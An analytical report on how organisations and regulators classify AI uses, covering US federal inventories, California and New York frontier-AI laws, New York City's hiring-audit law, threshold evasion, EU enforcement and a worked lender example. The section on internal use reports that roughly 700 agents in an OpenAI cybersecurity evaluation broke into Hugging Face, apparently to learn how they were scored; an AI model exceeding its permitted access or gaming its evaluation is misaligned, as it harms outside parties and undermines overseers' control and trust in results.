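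In more than half of the downgrades, the agency reasoned that the AI wasn't "the principal basis" for a decision. The downgraded uses include software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. An official may decide what to do about each threat, but the sorting affects which ones she sees first. An agency that examines only the final decision will miss this influence, as with the ranking of job applicants.

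Agencies also decided that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact weren't high-impact, about one for every four they labelled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the "principal basis" definition "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Agencies would find that test easier to apply and would notice growing reliance sooner, but it would also cover spell-checking a decision letter unless the rule exempted clerical help.

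Agencies often publish little information about an AI use even when they label it high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required details about how the agency manages the risks.

The entries aren't always reliable. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries in the IRS's June 2025 inventory, and more than a quarter of all entries didn't state the expected benefit. The IRS had also omitted AI that its contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, including biometric technology. IRS officials told GAO they hadn't known ID.me was using AI.

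IRS policy requires teams to update a tool's inventory entry when the tool's purpose or risks change, and to check the entry at least once a year. But the instructions for staff didn't explain when extending a tool to another unit required a new entry. The team responsible for the inventory had also lost more than three quarters of its staff and suspended its quality reviews in early 2025.

### AI use that employers don't know about

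Registers also miss tools that staff never mention. Half of US employees used AI at work in early 2026, up from 21% in mid-2023, though only 13% used it daily, according to Gallup figures in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026).

In a survey of US workers by KPMG (2025), half used AI tools without clear authorisation, 53% avoided disclosing when they had used AI, and 58% relied on AI output without assessing it thoroughly. The survey was part of a study of more than 48,000 workers in 47 countries, 57% of whom admitted to concealing how they used AI at work, according to HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025).

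More recent surveys suggest that unreported use is common, but their estimates of how common vary widely. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* cites a finding by the computer maker Lenovo that up to a third of employees at large organisations used AI without oversight from their IT department. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* cites a report by the careers website Resume Now that 76% of 1,020 employees had used AI tools they found themselves. If Gallup is right that only half of US employees use AI at work at all, 76% is too high for the US workforce as a whole.

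Using AI without authorisation doesn't always mean breaking a rule. In the Resume Now survey, 41% of workers said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance, and workers with no policy to follow have no reason to hide what they use. An employer that wants a complete register could start by asking staff which parts of their work would take much longer if AI stopped working. Staff can answer without naming a forbidden product, and their answers would show how much they rely on AI, which a list of approved software can't do. They will answer more honestly if nobody gets into trouble for it.

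Informal use may also leave no records. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes National Archives guidance that exempts federal staff from the usual recordkeeping rules when they use AI for "personal convenience." The exemption makes sense for rewording an email, but if a personal habit gradually becomes the way an office prepares its decisions, an auditor may have no record of when that happened.

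### Thresholds for models and their developers

Some laws regulate AI models or the companies that develop them, whatever the models are used for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and treats computing power as a measure of cost and the number of users as a measure of downstream impact. The main options measure different things:

| Threshold | What it measures | What it can miss |
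|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The computing cost of making the model | Abilities the model gains from tools or from longer reasoning |
| Developer's revenue | The developer's size and ability to bear the cost of compliance | Small firms with influential models |
| Number of users | How widely people use the model | Consequential use by a few people inside a company |
| Tested capability | What the model can do | Abilities that nobody tested for |

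California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning. A company that trains a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

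The revenue test applies only to companies that already meet the compute test, so it just determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties. A small company with a very powerful model still has some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with the governor, it largely follows California's approach, but it gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents instead of California's 15 days. According to the California report, Illinois legislators were considering a bill in June 2025 on published safety plans and annual outside audits.

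Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. For a standard language model, it is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable values and tokens are pieces of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. Its owner can then let it reason for longer, connect it to a search engine and a code editor, or have twenty copies check each other's work. All of these can make it more capable without adding a single operation to its training.

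Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and capability. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. A fixed compute threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was meant to include.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no compute threshold. They argue that whether a model counts as frontier also depends on its tools, permissions and environment. This definition describes the technology better, but developers can't use it to determine before training which legal duties will apply. The California report recommends reviewing thresholds regularly and replacing the metric itself if necessary. Senate Bill 53 partly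 follows this advice by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the bill's definitions every year from 2027.

A capability threshold has to specify which abilities count. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems. A supporter could answer that a precursor is only useful as a warning if it appears early, but the list can't separate dangerous systems from routine ones if ordinary office assistants already have the traits.

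One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Greg Casar, has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. AI already does some of the research at the companies that develop it, so legislators would still have to decide how much of that research AI may do.

All these duties fall on the developer, not on companies that use its model, so a company still has to classify its own uses. California requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and an employer could treat that report as a prompt to check the tools that will run on the model.

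### Internal use at AI companies

AI companies use their most capable models internally, sometimes before releasing them. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from this internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those risks before using a model extensively internally, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

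The law counts a single incident as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also does not define "extensively", so each developer has to decide when its internal use has grown enough to need a review.

By contrast, the EU AI Act's recitals suggest that a developer's purely internal use of its own model shouldn't trigger the obligations for general-purpose models, as long as the use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Recitals explain the law but don't impose duties themselves. The exception would cover using the model to tidy up meeting notes, but not to rank the developer's job applicants. Models that pose systemic risk don't qualify.

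OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) shows how quickly internal use can grow. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or more than $500,000 over a 220-day working year.

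If OpenAI had classified its agents in March as assistants that usually needed help, the description would have been out of date within seven months. A single register entry for "research assistance" would also hide large differences between tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Staff will be tempted to stop checking the monitoring long before they stop checking the serving code, so a useful register would list the two separately.

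Internal use can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The nonprofit evaluator METR found that about 700 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

The evaluation had no customers and made no decisions about anyone, so a threshold based on product releases or consequential decisions would not have covered it. One based on what the agents could reach might have, if the company had accurately understood their access.

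### When to classify a use again

OMB defines a "significant modification" as a change to an AI application, or to the context of its use, that would make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. An organisation can apply the same test by asking whether someone who read only the register entry would now be wrong about what the tool does.

However, OMB's requirements for continuing monitoring and updated impact assessments apply only to uses an agency has already classified as high-impact. A minor tool that is growing in importance falls outside them until somebody reclassifies it. Reassessment triggers therefore have to cover every use in the register, including those below the threshold, and the reassessment has to be quick. In most cases, the person who makes or notices the change can answer two or three questions and send the use for a fuller review only if an answer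 has changed.

Six changes should prompt this check:

1. *A new permission.* The organisation should check a tool again before it can send messages, spend money, delete files or change records without approval. The break-in at Hugging Face is the strongest evidence for this trigger, because the harm came from what the agents could reach and not from any decision the company had asked them to make. It is also the easiest trigger to enforce, since an administrator usually has to grant the permission.

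2. *New data.* An assistant that could search only the staff handbook needs another look before it can search personnel files. OMB requires agencies to watch for changes in the data that high-impact systems use. The case for extending this to minor tools is mostly a matter of reasoning. A tool can't reveal or misjudge someone's medical history if it has no access to it.

3. *A new purpose or group of people.* The IRS's audit tool shows why a similar goal isn't enough to keep two uses under one entry. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a new purpose can also turn a deployer into a provider. Another department's request for access is a good moment to ask what it wants the tool for.

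4. *A replacement model.* OpenAI's figures suggest that what agents can do unaided may change substantially within months. But many model updates make no difference to a particular office task, and a full reassessment after each one would produce a great many false inclusions. A sensible first step is to run the same fifty inputs through the old and new versions. If the new one has started offering opinions or filling in missing facts, the use needs a proper review.

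5. *Higher volume.* The IRS's voice bots and chatbots handled just over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025, according to GAO. If the error rate stayed the same, almost five times as many taxpayers would have received a wrong answer. An organisation can calculate when volume justifies an assessment by dividing its cost by the expected saving per use. In the earlier hiring example, $15,000 ÷ $4 gives 3,750 applications a year. The count should cover every team that uses the same model for the same task, or the 300 managers with their pay reviews will never reach it.

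6. *Fewer human checks.* An IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, Will reported in October 2026. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks. If an agency classified a tool on the assumption that someone would check each output, losing those staff invalidates the classification. Reliance can also grow without any cuts, as KPMG's finding about unchecked output suggests. No single event marks the change, so the organisation needs a regular review, at least once a year, of how long reviewers spend on each file, how often they open the original documents and how often they overrule the software.

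## Preventing evasion of a threshold

A reassessment trigger works only if the person who notices a change is willing to report it. Reporting may lead to an expensive audit or awkward questions from rejected applicants, so an organisation has a reason to conclude that nothing important has changed. A hiring law in New York City is the best-documented example of what can result.

### New York City's hiring law

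New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when they screen people for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

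"Substantially assist" could cover a great deal, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed it in rules issued in April 2023. Under those rules, the law applies only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the software's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

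An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% is therefore not covered by the law, even though the score could change many outcomes. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that two employers can use identical models but have different duties because they describe their internal processes differently. Software that rejects applicants before anyone reads their files should still be covered, because the employer relies on the output alone at that stage. But an employer can easily leave that stage out by describing only the final one.

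In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The result was similar among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, which accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

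The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or shops. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. These limits matter less for the audits, which the law requires employers to publish.

### Why silence proves so little

*Null Compliance* gives seven possible reasons for finding no audit or notice on an employer's website. The employer may not use a hiring tool of this kind, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may prefer to keep its audit private, or may have sent its notices by email or post. The documents may also be on a part of the website that the students didn't check.

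The 373 employers without a published audit could nearly all be complying with the law or nearly all be breaking it, and the students would have found the same thing, because the employers' websites look the same either way. When the researchers asked, 26 employers replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them, which nobody outside those companies could check.

One employer said it had stopped using AI hiring tools for New York jobs to comply. That is lawful, and applicants who want a person to read their files might consider it a success. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

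The published audits probably also give too favourable a picture. They report impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination cases. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though the researchers couldn't find out why.

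Employers have a reason to hide a bad result. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit biased tools, but a rejected applicant could use a published ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one tool. A large discrimination case can cost more.

### What happened when the state checked

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One company may account for several of the 17, but the city clearly missed many potential violations.

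Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit, so these should have been the easy cases. Neither review tested a company that hadn't published one, so the 17 violations don't help estimate how many of the companies without a published audit are breaking the law.

The city relied on complaints to find the rest. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports two real complaints in two years. A working hotline would have helped only a little, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them don't know they have a reason to complain.

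The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is weak, since the department had hardly looked for any. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

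### How to stay below a line

In New York, an employer could avoid the law by saying nothing. Laws that require a company to classify its AI are harder to avoid, and each way of avoiding them leaves evidence.

A company can split one system into parts so that each falls below the threshold. Instead of a ranking tool, our employer could buy several CV-reading modules and register each as clerical. An auditor can look for signs of this by checking whether one module's output becomes another's input and whether all of them contribute to the same decision. The auditor can also switch off one module and see whether the list of people invited to interview changes. Engineers often divide software for good reasons, so the auditor should care more about what the modules do together than about why someone separated them.

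A narrow description of a tool's purpose can evade a threshold even if the tool isn't split into parts. A tool might be registered as one that "organises applications" while recruiters use it to sort applications by a column headed "fit". To catch this, an auditor should compare the official description with the supplier's demonstration, the training slides, the on-screen labels and the usage logs. Some New York employers published statements that they didn't rely *solely* on automated tools. Even if true, such statements don't put a tool out of scope, because the rules also cover a score that counts for more than any other criterion.

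If a law's threshold depends on human involvement, a company can evade it by adding a reviewer who approves everything. An approval rate near 100% is suspicious if the reviewers also spend too little time on each file to have read it, and planting errors in the files can settle whether they are checking them. An employer could evade New York's rules by adding a second criterion, for example by giving the software's score 49% of the weight and a recruiter's "overall impression" 51%. If the recruiter sees the score first and her marks correlate very highly with it, the software may be deciding almost everything. Ideally, her marks would be compared with those of a recruiter who hasn't seen the scores.

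If the threshold is a number, a company can keep its figure just under the limit. This is easier to detect across many cases than in a single one. Suppose an auditor finds 12 uses scoring within two points below a cut-off and only 3 within two points above it. If each use were equally likely to land on either side, 12 or more of the 15 would fall below the cut-off less than 2% of the time. The auditor should then read those 12 files, because some companies may have got below the line by making real improvements that a threshold ought to encourage, such as removing a tool's power to reject people.

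The opposite method is to disclose everything, so that nothing stands out. Companies do this to investors with boilerplate risk factors, and an employer could do it to applicants by attaching the same AI notice to every job advertisement, whether the software ranks people or checks spelling. A quick test is to ask someone outside the company to pick out the consequential uses from the disclosures alone. The New York students faced a milder version of this problem, because employers had placed their audits and notices among privacy policies, diversity statements and pay reports. Of the documents the students thought might be relevant, only 31% were audit reports and 20% were notices. Untidy websites could explain much of that, but the disclosures are just as hard for applicants to find.

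### Evidence from older thresholds

AI thresholds are too new for there to be much evidence on how often companies use these methods. Thresholds in environmental law, banking and company reporting have a longer record, although none is a close match for AI.

EU law requires an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects, and governments may set size thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland set its threshold at 200 hectares for new forests and 50 hectares for peat extraction. In 1999, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96) that Ireland had failed to ensure that developers couldn't escape assessment by splitting their projects. Five neighbouring 40-hectare peat sites, for example, would cover 200 hectares without any of them reaching the 50-hectare threshold. Ireland didn't dispute that no peat extraction project had ever been assessed,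 even though small-scale extraction had become mechanised and was destroying valuable bogs.

The Irish case is good evidence that a threshold can miss a whole industry, but weaker evidence of deliberate evasion, because the Court judged Ireland's legislation, not landowners' motives. The comparison with AI also fails because changes to software are harder to see. A bog stays in place and is measurable from the air, while a company can quickly rearrange its software without outsiders noticing.

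US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he tried to avoid the report by buying cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank. Splitting transactions for this purpose had been a federal crime since 1986, even if the money was lawful. The US Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction in 1994 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew the splitting was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove this the same year.

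In Ratzlaf's case, the money was counted by a bank clerk who had no reason to help him hide it. With AI, the company that would owe the duty usually measures its own use. Four deposits of $9,000 also add up to $36,000, whereas the combined effect of four "slight" influences on a hiring decision can't be known without testing them together.

The best statistical evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires an outside auditor to examine a company's internal financial controls. Companies were exempt if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. (In 2020 the SEC also exempted many larger companies with revenue under $100 million.) A company calculates its float using the share price on a single day each year, which makes the figure easy to manage. If outsiders hold 10 million shares worth $7.80 each, the float is $78 million.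 The company can reduce it to $74.9 million by buying back 400,000 of those shares at that price.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies with a reason to stay below the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, had fewer shares held by outsiders and released more bad news than comparable companies. Ewens, Xiao and Xu, in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found unusually many companies just below several thresholds based on public float. They used how far companies would go to stay below these thresholds to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost a typical US public company about 4% of its market value.

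Researchers could detect this bunching because share prices and share counts are public. Most AI thresholds are not based on a public figure, and where one exists, such as training compute, the developer calculates it. Companies that stayed small to avoid the audit also gave up investment and growth, whereas a company can reword an entry in an AI register without such a sacrifice. The Sarbanes-Oxley evidence may therefore understate how readily companies would avoid an AI threshold.

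### Judging connected systems together

The most direct way to prevent evasion by splitting a system is to assess its parts together. The European Commission does this in its draft guidelines on high-risk AI, saying it wants to prevent "circumvention" by system design. Horion, a lawyer quoted in a Pinsent Masons article, said the draft "effectively closes potential avenues for fragmentation or artificial segmentation".

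It is hard to decide where the system ends. The draft lets procedural and preparatory functions keep their exemption if they are genuinely separable and don't feed into outputs that materially influence an individual case. A calendar tool that books interviews after a recruiter has chosen the candidates should keep its exemption, but a tool that decides which applications appear on the recruiter's first screen should not.

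Another paragraph of the draft is much stricter. It denies the exemption to any system that influences a decision jointly with others or belongs to a larger interconnected setup, such as an AI agent. Read literally, this would make an agent's interview reminders high-risk just because the agent also does other things. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the paragraph refers back to a passage on a different subject, and elsewhere the draft covers linked actions only if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The final version should repeat that condition here, or many harmless functions will be wrongly treated as high-risk as agents spread through office software.

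Judging systems together also creates work for suppliers. A company that sells software for extracting qualifications from CVs may not know that a customer has connected it to a ranking tool. The customer, as the deployer, is better placed to see the whole chain. It can start from a decision and trace back every AI output that reached the person or program that made the decision. This takes an hour or two for one hiring process, but much longer in a company where dozens of AI agents pass work to each other.

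### Presumptions and public claims

A presumption like the one in Colorado's draft rules puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds nearly all the evidence. If New York had presumed that any software scoring job applicants was covered, the 23 employers that considered themselves exempt would have had to show how little weight they gave any scores.

The presumption burdens companies that have to prove a negative. A small firm might buy recruitment software for the calendar, ignore the scores that come with it, and have no records to prove this. To limit the burden, the presumption should start from something an outsider can observe, such as a score beside each applicant's name, and the regulator should publish a short list of evidence that is enough to rebut it. For the small firm, a dated record of a setting that hides the scores from recruiters should be enough.

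Requiring companies to register claimed exemptions publicly makes them commit to a position. The EU has kept this requirement in a shorter form and calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The main advantage is that a registered claim, unlike silence, can be shown to be false. Suppose New York required every large employer to file one line stating that it uses no scoring software, that it uses some but considers it out of scope, or that it has published an audit. The 373 employers without a published audit would then be grouped by the claims they made, which an investigator could check, and a false claim would be easier to punish than silence. The city doesn't currently keep a central collection of the audits.

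Companies can avoid registration by claiming that a tool was never in scope, so the duty to file should cover those claims too, at least for tools that score or rank people. A one-line filing takes very little effort, but somebody has to read the filings, and an honest company may worry that a public exemption will attract journalists and lawyers.

### What Article 80 allows

The EU's power to act on a false exemption is in the European Commission's *Article 80*. The procedure begins when a national authority has "sufficient reason" to think that a system its provider has exempted is really high-risk:

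1. The authority evaluates the system against the conditions for the exemption.
2. If the system is high-risk, the authority requires the provider to bring it into compliance by a set date.
3. If the provider misses that date, it faces a fine.
4. If the provider misclassified the system *in order to circumvent* the requirements, it faces a fine for that as well.

A provider that made an honest mistake gets a chance to correct it before any fine, which seems fair when the guidelines are still a draft and experts disagree about many cases. The drawback is that the authority has to prove that a provider intended to evade the rules. A sales presentation that promises to "pick your best candidates" would help if the provider had registered the same product as preparatory, as would an earlier internal assessment that reached the opposite conclusion, but a careful evader won't leave such evidence.

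The Article 80 procedure is for systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3), so it doesn't obviously cover a product that its provider says was never on the list of high-risk uses. Authorities would have to rely on their more general powers for such products.

The words "sufficient reason" don't rule out random checks, because Article 80 also allows authorities to perform "appropriate checks", taking into account the information in the EU database. An authority could draw registered exemptions at random, ask for the written assessment behind each one, and open a full evaluation only if the assessment looks wrong. How well any of this works is unknown, because the rules for listed high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027.

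### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a provider saves S by misclassifying a system, an authority checks a share q of cases, and a provider that gets caught pays a fine F. Misclassifying stops being profitable on average when

q × F > S, or F > S ÷ q.

With a saving of €30,000 and checks on 2% of cases, the fine must exceed €30,000 ÷ 0.02 = €1.5 million.

The €30,000 figure is close to an official estimate. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission puts the extra compliance cost of certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. At those costs, the necessary fine would be about €1.2 million to €2 million.

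The calculation assumes that the provider cares only about money, treats a small chance of a large fine as equal to its average cost, and knows how often the authority checks. It also assumes that the provider keeps the €30,000 even if caught and, least realistically, that every check of a misclassified system ends in a fine. If inspectors recognise only 60% of the misclassified systems they examine, the fine has to exceed €2.5 million, and the need to prove a purpose raises it further.

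Repeated checks reduce the fine needed to deter evasion. If the authority draws a new 2% sample every year, a system that stays on the market for five years has a 9.6% chance of being checked at least once. A fine of about €312,000 would then be enough to offset a one-time saving of €30,000. An authority that can't impose very large fines should therefore keep old exemptions in the pool it samples from.

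Small companies are harder to deter because their fines are capped lower. Article 99 of the AI Act generally caps fines for breaches of providers' duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the cap is whichever is lower. A provider with €10 million of turnover can be fined at most €300,000. On these assumptions, the authority would have to check 10% of cases to deter it with a single round of checks. If the authority checked only 2%, the cap would be too low to deter any small or medium-sized provider with turnover below €50 million. Deterrence is probably stronger than this calculation implies, because such a company may fear an order to withdraw its only product more than the fine.

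New York City reviewed only companies that had already published an audit, so an employer that published nothing had almost no chance of being checked. Doubling the maximum penalty would therefore have done almost nothing to deter evasion.

### How many random checks are enough

Authorities and auditors usually prefer to check cases that look suspicious, which finds more violations per hour of work. But these checks can't show how common wrong exemptions are, and companies soon learn what looks suspicious. Checking a random sample gives an estimate of how common wrong exemptions are, and no company can make sure it won't be selected.

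Suppose 5% of exempted uses are wrongly exempted. The chance that a single random check finds nothing wrong is 0.95, and the chance that n checks all find nothing wrong is 0.95ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong exemption, the auditor needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The smallest whole number that works is 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049.

This assumes that the auditor chooses at random, that the register is much larger than the sample, and that the auditor always recognises a wrong exemption. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the number rises to 119. It also rises, to 299, if only 1% of exemptions are wrong. The auditor needs fewer checks in a small register. If five of 100 exemptions are wrong, 45 checks are enough.

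If an auditor checks 59 exemptions in the register and finds none that are wrong, the rate of wrong exemptions is probably below 5%, but the register may still contain some. If the auditor finds three, the best estimate is 5%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. This estimate is too imprecise to compare one year with the next, but it is good enough to distinguish a register with a few mistakes from one too unreliable to trust.

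The same 59 checks can also deter evasion. In a register of about 2,950 exempted uses, they cover 2% of the uses, which is the rate used to calculate the fine. In a register ten times as large, 59 checks would still give a 95% chance of finding a wrong exemption, but each company's chance of a check would be only 0.2%, and the fine would have to exceed €15 million. An authority therefore has to do more checks as the register grows if it wants to deter evasion rather than only find out whether there is a problem.

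### The burden on honest companies

One objection is that these measures mostly affect companies that have done nothing wrong. If 5% of exemptions are wrong, about 56 of the 59 checks will be of correct ones. Honest companies will also have to keep records to rebut presumptions, register tools that never needed supervision, and trace connections between pieces of software that affect no one.

Enforcing rules against evasion can harm people whose underlying activity is lawful, as happened with the requirement to report cash transactions over $10,000. For years the IRS seized money from people who had made repeated deposits below the limit. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these cases and found that in 91% the money seemed to come from lawful sources. Some small-business owners lost their working capital because of a pattern of deposits. Congress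 restricted such seizures in 2019.

Random checks cost little and benefit honest companies. If answering a check takes €1,000 of staff time, the 56 unnecessary checks cost €56,000 in total, or about €20 for each correctly exempted use in the register. Without checks, a provider that wrongly exempts its ranking tool saves €30,000 in compliance costs and can undercut a competitor that classified the same kind of tool correctly, and that competitor may lose the sale.

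That reply is less convincing for presumptions and for judging connected systems together, because those measures create work for every company they cover, even if it is never checked. They are easier to justify for uses that score, rank or reject people, where a false exclusion does the most harm, than for general office software. The seizures also support the EU's decision to let providers correct honest mistakes before it fines them, even though this weakens deterrence a little. A company that has written down its reasons for an exemption can answer most checks by sending that page.

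## Working through one organisation's AI register

An organisation often has to apply several thresholds to the same AI use, and the results can conflict. Take an invented lender with shares listed in New York and $300 million of annual pre-tax income, which hires staff and lends to consumers in Germany and Colorado. Its AI register contains six uses:

- *Meeting summaries.* An assistant takes notes at internal meetings, except those of hiring panels and credit committees.
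- *Letter correction.* A tool corrects the style of letters that staff have written to customers.
- *Applicant ranking.* Software scores about 6,000 job applicants a year, and recruiters read the files near the top.
- *Credit memos.* A model reads a consumer's loan application and writes a memo ending in "approve" or "decline". A loan officer then decides.
- *Coding agent.* An agent writes software and can change live systems, including payments, without anyone's approval.
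- *Forecast assistant.* A model drafts the quarterly forecast of income and loan losses, which the finance director checks and publishes.

### The six uses under four tests

The investor column below shows whether a failure of the tool would matter to a reasonable investor. It doesn't show whether the lender has to disclose the use. The EU guidelines and Colorado's rules are still drafts, so some of the legal answers could change.

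| Use | Material to investors? | High-risk under the EU AI Act? | Covered by Colorado's act? | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | No: a bad summary costs little | No: not a listed use | No: it only summarises for people to read | Level I: few people and little at stake |
| Letter correction | No: staff still write and send the letters | No: not a listed use | No: it only helps staff with drafting | Level II: many customers and their data |
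| Applicant ranking | Probably not: the likely cost is small beside income | Yes: it evaluates job candidates | Yes: the ranking affects who gets a job | Level III: thousands could lose the chance of a job |
| Credit memos | Yes: most lending income depends on them | Yes: they assess people's creditworthiness | Yes: the recommendation affects who gets a loan | Level III: a wrong refusal could cost someone a house purchase |
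| Coding agent | Unclear: a huge loss is possible but very unlikely | No: changing code isn't a listed use | No: it makes no decision about a person | Level III: a fault could reach every customer |
| Forecast assistant | Yes: investors trade on the forecast | No: it evaluates nobody | No: the forecast is about the company | Level II: investors could lose money, but it uses no personal data |

The impact score is the sum of ratings from 0 to 4 on five factors, and the total is converted to one of Canada's four levels. Any use rated 4 for harm to health or finances would be at least Level III, but none of the six uses has that rating.

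| Use | Health | Finances | People affected | Personal data | Complexity | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 (20%) |
| Letter correction | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 (35%) |
| Applicant ranking | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 (55%) |
| Credit memos | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 (65%) |
| Coding agent | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 13 (65%) |
| Forecast assistant | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 (35%) |

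### Where the tests disagree

If Level III is the cut-off for the score, the four tests give the same result for three uses. The credit memos meet every threshold, while the meeting summaries and the letter corrector meet none.

The applicant ranker matters under every test except the investor one. Suppose the lender's lawyers estimate a 5% chance each year of a $3 million discrimination settlement. The expected loss is $150,000, or 0.05% of income, and even the full $3 million is 1%. A suitable job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects might lose months of wages. The lender could reasonably leave the ranker out of its annual report and still, starting in January 2027, owe each Colorado applicant a notice.

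The forecast assistant matters only under the investor test. If it overlooks $6 million of new loan losses and the finance director doesn't notice, the lender will overstate the income of an average quarter ($75 million) by 8%. This tool and the letter corrector both have an impact score of 7 points, so the total doesn't distinguish between the kinds of harm they could cause.

The coding agent falls outside both laws because they deal mainly with decisions about people, and it makes none. Colorado's law also excludes activities relating to technologies used for "system reliability", which is how an engineer might describe much of the agent's work. Yet one bad change could stop payments for every customer. The agent could also change who gets a loan by rewriting the software behind the credit memos. The memo tool would then need a new review, even if the engineers had only asked for a reliability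 fix.

The agent reaches Level III partly for a poor reason, since 4 of its 13 points come from complexity. A twenty-line script with the same access could delete the same payment records, but it might get 0 for complexity, which would leave it with 9 points, or 45%, and put it at Level II. The lender therefore needs a separate question about what a tool can do without approval.

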